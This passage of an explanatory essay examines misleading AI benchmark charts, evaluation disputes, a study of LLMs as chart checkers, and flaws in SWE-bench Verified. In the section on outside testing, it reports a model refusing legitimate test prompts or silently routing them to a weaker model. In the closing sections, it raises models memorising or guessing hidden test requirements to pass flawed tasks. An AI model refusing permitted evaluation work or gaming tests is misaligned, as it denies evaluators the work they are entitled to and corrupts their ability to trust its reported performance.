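Grok 3 was 6.7 points ahead of o3-mini in xAI's comparison but 9.3 points behind when both models had one attempt. An OpenAI employee pointed out the mismatch on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI had only followed OpenAI's practice.

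OpenAI had mixed the two methods, but Data Phoenix explained that OpenAI wanted to show that o3-mini with one attempt could beat the older o1 model with 64. OpenAI gave the extra attempts to the model it expected to lose, whereas xAI gave them to the model it was selling.

xAI did disclose the method. It named cons@64 in the text of its post and published the single-attempt scores too, so a reader who knew the term could have worked out the problem. Other people in the argument objected that no comparison is fair unless it accounts for computing budgets. They had a point, because one model may reason for much longer than another in a single attempt. But this is hardly a defence of a chart that gave one model 64 attempts and its rival one.

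A smaller complaint about the livestream came from a viewer quoted in *Go Grok Yourself* (Mowshowitz, 2025), who noticed that xAI had left the full o3 model out of its chart and added o3's numbers. xAI had a reasonable excuse, since OpenAI had not yet released o3. Mowshowitz also assumed that xAI had been selective about the few benchmarks it showed. However, a table in xAI's launch post did show Google's Gemini 2.0 beating Grok 3 by 44.3% to 43.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

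### Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 charts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) charts how performance and cost change with the model's effort setting, which controls how much work it puts into a task. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model, at half the cost per task.

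Axis ranges matter a lot for claims like this. If two models score 70% and 72%, the gap takes up 2% of the chart's height on an axis from 0 to 100, and a third of it on an axis from 68 to 74. The second axis would be misleading on a bar chart. It is more defensible on a line chart, since readers look at the positions of points and a full axis could squash every line together.

Critics said an Opus 5 launch chart contained errors and had badly chosen axis ranges. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw the chart as a case of too much trust in a model's output. These complaints are much less documented than the ones about Grok 3. It is unclear how large the errors were or whether Anthropic corrected them, so the case is weak evidence for any conclusion about Anthropic.

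Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* describes how Anthropic replaced another chart, for Claude Sonnet 5. The original plotted score against cost on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and showed Sonnet 5 trailing the older Opus 4.8. The new chart made Sonnet 5 look far more competitive, and its cost axis went up to $50 instead of about $10. Anthropic explained in a changelog that the original had used a simpler method than its standard one and had underestimated the model.

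Schmalbach, a software developer, accepted that the new method might be better but objected to how Anthropic made the switch. He wanted the company to publish both charts with their data and a dated explanation of the difference, so readers would not have to compare screenshots.

Anthropic had given the model a larger budget in the new test, and the chart needed a longer axis to fit the higher costs, so the change is not suspicious in itself. Given the changelog, Schmalbach's description of the evidence as "tampered with" is also too strong. His request for both data tables is harder to dismiss, because a company has more reason to recheck a chart that makes its product look bad than one that makes it look good. The corrected charts will therefore tend to favour the company, even if every correction is honest.

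### Whether the errors matter

The most forgiving view is that the GPT-5 charts were a harmless slip, because OpenAI had the correct figures on its website. This defence is fairly convincing for the coding chart, where the correct scores also appeared on the slide.

Miah published his criticism two weeks after the launch and took the corrected coding chart from OpenAI's launch post. But for the deception chart, he repeated the false 50% from the video and never mentioned the published rate of 16.5%. If a critic examining these charts closely could miss the correction, many casual viewers probably did too, though one case doesn't show how many people kept the wrong impression.

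PC Gamer was harsher. It saw the charts as a sign of complacency typical of the AI industry, and found it "thoroughly unnerving" that people's safety might depend on the same company. The charge of carelessness fits the evidence, but the charts are much weaker evidence of problems with OpenAI's safety work. The company's system card had the correct deception figures, and the people who test its models may have had nothing to do with the livestream.

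*The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on better AI evaluation, blamed careless charts on commercial pressure. Companies use the same results to advertise a model, impress investors and decide whether a release is safe, and have less and less time to produce them. The paper listed cut-off axes, selective reporting and missing context as common faults. It also mentioned a complaint that Anthropic had published its Claude Opus 4.1 results without error bars, which would have shown how uncertain the scores were.

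Miah went further than PC Gamer and accused OpenAI of managing how people perceived its model. He accepted that a few charts could be honest mistakes. His case rested on the 477-task subset, which OpenAI had in fact chosen months before the rival score appeared. (He also gave the number of missing tasks as 13, when it was 23.)

Grok 3 would have been a better example for him. Somebody at xAI had to decide to put a 64-attempt score beside a single-attempt score, whereas a tired employee can copy the wrong bar by accident. That decision does not prove an intent to mislead, because xAI named the method. Selective comparison should still worry readers more than any other fault, because they can study such a chart carefully and get the ranking wrong.

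Labs sometimes publish unflattering comparisons. Onyx Digital Intelligence expected cherry-picking when it examined xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, but its paper *The table was honest* describes a table of ten benchmarks in which a competitor had the best score on seven. xAI had put those scores in bold. It also stated that it used the best score that rivals had reported or that was publicly available. A similar rule for Grok 3 would have required xAI to look for o3-mini's best result as well.

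Brundage instead attributes the fault to how people work with AI. There is no good evidence that this explains the GPT-5 slides. But as more staff use models to prepare charts, it becomes more important to know whether a model can catch a bad one.

### Models as chart checkers

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They first checked whether the models could read ordinary charts. They wrote a new 53-question version of a standard test for people and put each question to each model 120 times. All three did well, each beating the general public's results on at least 40 questions.

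The researchers then gave the models 2,855 misleading charts and 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading element, for 9,420 trials in total. In the prompt, they defined the possible faults and asked the model to name every fault in the chart, or to return an empty list if there were none.

The score for each answer was the number of faults the model correctly named, divided by the number of different faults in its list and the answer key combined. For a chart with one fault, a model scored 1 if it named only that fault, one third if it also named two imaginary faults, and 0 if it missed the real one.

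The misleading charts covered 57 combinations of fault and chart type, such as cherry-picked data on a line chart. The table shows the number of combinations on which a model's median score was about 1 or about 0. The last column is the number of imaginary faults divided by the 285 corrected charts.

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Combinations with median near 1 | Combinations with median near 0 | False faults per corrected chart |
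|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 21 | 20 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1% | 6 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 2 | 10 | 2.2 |

Claude was the best at finding faults, but it averaged almost one false alarm per corrected chart. A design team would soon ignore a checker like that. Some of the false alarms may be matters of taste, since the most common one was that something in the chart was too small. The study had no human participants for this task, so it does not show whether people would do better.

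Claude scored low on ordinary questions partly because it often explained its answers when the prompt asked for a single letter, and the automatic marking program counted some correct answers as wrong.

The models did better than average on "data-visual disproportion", the category that sounds closest to OpenAI's mismatched bars, but all three did poorly on cherry-picked line charts. That is unsurprising, because a chart image doesn't show the data that was left out. For example, no model could have found o3-mini's missing score in an image of the Grok 3 chart. Seto and colleagues suggest having models compare charts with the underlying data, which would work well for mismatched bars, although a few lines of ordinary code could also do this.

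Newer models are better at reading charts. Bluffbench tests whether a model reports what a plot shows when the pattern is unexpected. *Bluffbench is near saturation* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 were the first to score above 50% on its hardest cases, and that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 got nearly all of them right. The models that Seto and colleagues tested are therefore dated. But reading a chart correctly is a different skill from judging whether it is fair, and in their study, models that did well at the first did not always do well at the second.

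### What outside checks can repair

Independent testers can fix some of the problems with launch charts. Vals AI ran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the same simple agent it used for nearly every other model, and GPT-5 solved 69.0%. Running every task removes the dispute over omitted tasks, but scores still depend on the agent. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks with the simple agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex.

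Testers also depend on the labs for access. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this fallback happened every time. The EvalEval Coalition noted that METR, an independent evaluator, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its post on GPT-5.

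In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) made a related complaint about Claude Opus 5.5. He praised Anthropic's launch page as clear and specific, and did not accuse the company of dishonesty. But he objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its comparison with the previous model, because the company decides what customers can observe.

A flawed benchmark is a deeper problem, because even an independent tester who runs it perfectly will reproduce its flaws. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of such flaws. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks.

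The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training, a problem called contamination. This is hard to prevent because the tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the description and the exact code change. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

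The scores kept rising after that. Claude Opus 5, which tops Vals AI's table with 97%, passed 485 of the 500 tasks. Only about 418 tasks are free of the flaws that OpenAI's audit found, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered their solutions or become good at guessing what the hidden tests required, but the score alone can't show which. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top scores leave little room for improvement.

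In August 2025, critics and defenders of GPT-5 argued over a lead of two tasks on a benchmark in which OpenAI's audit later found about 82 defective tasks.

OpenAI now wants more benchmarks with privately written tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. This would reduce contamination but make outside scrutiny harder. Anyone can look up the `get_annotation` task and confirm that its test is unfair, but that will not be possible for a task that its owner keeps secret.
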